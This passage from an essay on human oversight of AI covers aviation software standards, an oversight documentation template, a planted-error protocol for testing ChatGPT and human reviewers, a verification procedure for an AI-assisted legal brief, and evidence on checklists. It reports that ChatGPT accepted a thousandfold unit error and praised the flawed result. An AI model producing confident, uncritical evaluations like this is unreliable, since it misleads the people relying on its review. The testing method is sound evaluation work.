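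Aviation has a more detailed rule. DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, bases the depth of testing on how much harm a failure could do. If a failure would be a major problem but not a disaster, the tests must run every statement in the program. If it could bring down the aircraft, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own, and someone other than the author must do much of the verification. The standard doesn't set the number of hours a reviewer needs, and a program can pass these tests even if its requirements were wrong. But a law firm could apply the principle by reading more of a judgment when the client's case depends on it than when the brief cites it for a routine point.

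### The documentation template of Gaube and colleagues

Gaube and colleagues propose a template that is most useful for the parts of a procedure that concern people. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system and its known weaknesses, the people who use it, and the setting. For each layer of oversight, it then describes the overseers, their authority and their tools. Finally, it sets out what they do in four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

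Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and head scans. In the hiring example, an AI system scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores. The hiring manager gets warnings about sound quality and transcription errors, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself.

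The example identifies a specific weakness, a signal that reveals it and a remedy. But it lets the manager intervene at her "own discretion" and sets no error rate at which she must disregard the score. Given the same warning, one manager might watch the interview while another accepted the score. The radiology example has the same gap. It lists uncertainty about when to intervene as a risk, but lets radiologists accept, reject or ignore the AI's output.

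The template mentions decision thresholds and escalation among an overseer's responsibilities, but it has no separate entry for the reference source or the number of outputs to check. The insulin example shows why the reference source should have its own entry. Someone who doubts the glucose sensor can verify its reading with a finger-prick blood test, but this test appears only as one of five options. A procedure could require it whenever the reading conflicts with how the person feels.

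Gaube and colleagues treat the points in the template as examples that users can change or leave out. They designed the template to expose flaws in an oversight arrangement, and it does that well. A firm could fill it in first, to find out who has the power to stop a brief, and then write the procedure.

### Testing a procedure with planted errors

Planted errors can test a written procedure as well as the people who follow it. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, sets out a protocol for such tests. Lavinda, a chemist, used it to test an AI system's ability to find errors, but a firm could use the same method on its human reviewers. It has five steps:

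1. Prepare a case with an answer that somebody has established independently.
2. Make a copy and change one fact.
3. Give each version to the AI in a new conversation, with a neutral request to evaluate it.
4. Tell the AI that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, without saying what.
5. Ask it to go through the data line by line for anything impossible or inconsistent.

Lavinda tried this in July 2026 on the free version of ChatGPT, using laboratory results written for the test about making adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. One version of the results was sound, and five others each had one planted error. ChatGPT found three of the five errors after the neutral request and all five after the remark about the teaching assistant.

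One of the errors ChatGPT missed at first was a change from 2.75 millilitres of a chemical to 2.75 litres. It rebuilt the calculation around a thousand times the right amount, reported a yield of 51.2% and praised the product's purity. When prompted, it identified the wrong unit but kept the 51.2%, although the correct yield was about 55.5%. Lavinda therefore recommends scoring detection and repair separately, so that a reviewer who spots a bad citation but replaces it with another bad one gets credit only for detection.

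Testing the sound version matters as much as testing the altered ones. With the sound version, ChatGPT kept the right yield throughout, but by the end it was calling a good melting point "almost too good". A tester who used only the altered versions would have seen the benefit of pressing the AI to look again, but not the unnecessary doubts.

Three out of five isn't a reliable estimate of the detection rate. Lavinda ran each case once, scored the answers alone while knowing which errors were planted, and couldn't identify the version of ChatGPT. Some of the altered cases also had more than one change.

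To test its reviewers, a law firm could take an old brief whose authorities it has already verified and make a copy with the word "not" removed from one quotation. It would give the two versions to different reviewers as part of their normal work, with the usual instructions and time. It would then record whether they found the error, whether they corrected it properly and whether they wrongly rejected anything. If they find the error only after being warned to look hard, the firm's everyday instructions are too weak. Lavinda also lists what to keep so that others can repeat a test, including the exact text of both versions, the unedited responses, and who scored them and how.

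### A procedure for the brief

The procedure below would fit on about a page. The last column shows which choices rest on evidence and which rest on judgement.

| Element | Rule | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | Check every authority, quotation and statement of fact, and each step of the argument. | Evidence that AI-assisted filings contain errors in citations, quotations and facts. Judgement for the argument. |
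| Reference source | Use the published judgment, a citator and the trial record, never another chatbot's answer. | Evidence. Three more chatbots didn't save the brief in *Noland*, and GPT-5 caught far more errors when it could look things up. |
| Depth | Match every part of the citation, search for the quoted words, read the passage and the pages around it, and look up later decisions. | Evidence for opening the source. Judgement for how far to read. |
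| Number | Check all 30 authorities in the final version. | Evidence. One bad citation can bring a sanction, and a random 10 would miss a single fault two times in three. |
| Missing authorities | List the cases you expect before reading the draft. Then search the binding courts on each main point for up to 4 hours. | Judgement. Nobody has measured how many omissions this finds. |
| Reviewers | A paralegal checks citations and quotations. A lawyer who practises in the field checks the rest. | Some evidence that experts rely too much on AI outside their field. Judgement for dividing the work. |
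| Time | Allow at least 5 hours for the authorities, starting two working days before the deadline. | Judgement. |
| Rejection | Mark each item right, wrong or doubtful. Fix or remove anything not marked right, then recheck the new text. If three authorities are wrong, stop. | Evidence for rechecking, from *Brooks*. Judgement for the number three. |
| Escalation | Either reviewer can stop the filing. A named partner who didn't work on the brief decides what happens next. | Judgement. |
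| Record | For each authority, note the paragraph read, one point learned from it, the result, the time taken and your initials. Save the approved file's hash, and file only that version. | Judgement, prompted by the wrong draft in *JMOR*. |
| Retesting | Test the tool and the reviewers after an update, for a new court or field of law, after an error in a filed brief, and every three months. | Evidence that error rates change between versions. Judgement for the interval. |

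The evidence is strongest on what to check and what to check it against. The hours, the limit of three wrong authorities and the three-month interval are guesses, and the firm should label them as such so that its staff know they can revise them. If the record shows that over a year of briefs the last two hours of searching never turned up a missing case, the firm can shorten the search. Retesting won't let the lawyer open fewer judgments, but it can show which checks need more of her time.

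The procedure takes at least 9 hours, an hour more than the AI tool saves in the earlier example, though some firms would have done some of these checks anyway. A firm that loses time overall has to decide that the better research is worth the extra time, find a tool that links to the judgments, or write this kind of brief without AI. Shortening the check until the tool appears to save time would be a mistake.

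Before adopting the procedure, the firm could give the same brief to two pairs of reviewers who haven't discussed it and compare their records. Some differences are normal, since even the experts in the study by Liu and colleagues disagreed on some misstated holdings. But if one pair reads whole judgments and the other reads single paragraphs, the rule on how much to read needs rewriting.

### Whether checklists become ritual

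People can complete a checklist without doing what it asks. The best-known evidence on whether checklists work comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has the team confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

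Urbach and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had adopted surgical checklists province-wide. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance, and complications barely changed, although the hospitals reported very high compliance. Ontario had fewer deaths to prevent, and neither study had a control group, so other changes could have affected both results. But the Ontario figures are a good reason not to treat reported compliance as proof that a checklist is working.

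A plane crash in Dallas in 1988 shows how reading a checklist aloud can fail. As the crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 prepared for take-off, one of them read out "flaps" and the first officer replied with the correct setting. Investigators concluded that the flaps weren't extended. The plane crashed just after take-off, killing 14 people. The first officer could give the right answer without looking, because it was the same on most flights.

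"Citation checked: yes" has the same weakness, because the answer is nearly always yes. The procedure for the brief therefore requires the reviewer to write down a point learned from each judgment, which she can't do from habit. She could still get the point from a language model, so the firm needs to check a few of these notes against the judgments and plant an occasional error. Keeping the list short also helps, because people learn to stop looking when they repeatedly check items that never reveal a problem.

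### Whether fixed rules age

Permission to check less goes out of date much faster than an instruction to open the published judgment, so it should have an expiry date. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which grants such permission, lasts 12 months, and the company can ask for only one extension, of up to another 12 months.

A firm can give each permission its own expiry date. Suppose it lets a paralegal spend less time checking quotations because the tool did well in October's test. The rule should give the date of the test and the version of the tool, and lapse after three months or at the next update. If everyone forgets to retest, the firm goes back to the fuller check. That wastes some time, but without an expiry date the firm could end up relying on a test of a version it no longer uses.

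### Whether procedures crowd out judgement

The Utah Medical Board (2026) made this objection to the state's prescription pilot in April. It argued that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", and that patients who aren't reassessed may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, noting that a physician still reviewed every refill in phase one. That answer doesn't cover phase two, when patients can receive the medicine before a physician looks at the case.

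The objection is strongest when the important fact isn't on the list. The AI asks about side effects and new symptoms, which covers much of what a careful doctor would ask. But a doctor who has known a patient for ten years may notice that she sounds confused, even if none of the questions cover confusion. Doctronic argues, however, that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, a fixed set of questions could improve on much of current practice, though not on the careful reassessment that the board describes.

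Applying written rules still requires judgement. When a Doctronic physician asked for more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewing the same case under the same protocol usually thought it unnecessary.

A procedure can leave room for the reviewer's judgment by setting a minimum and letting her go beyond it. The lawyer should be able to stop the brief because something seems wrong, even if every item has passed and she can't yet say what. She also needs time to think. If checking the 30 authorities takes all the hours the firm allows, she will finish the list without asking whether the argument would persuade a judge. Having a paralegal check the citations and quotations leaves her more time for that question.
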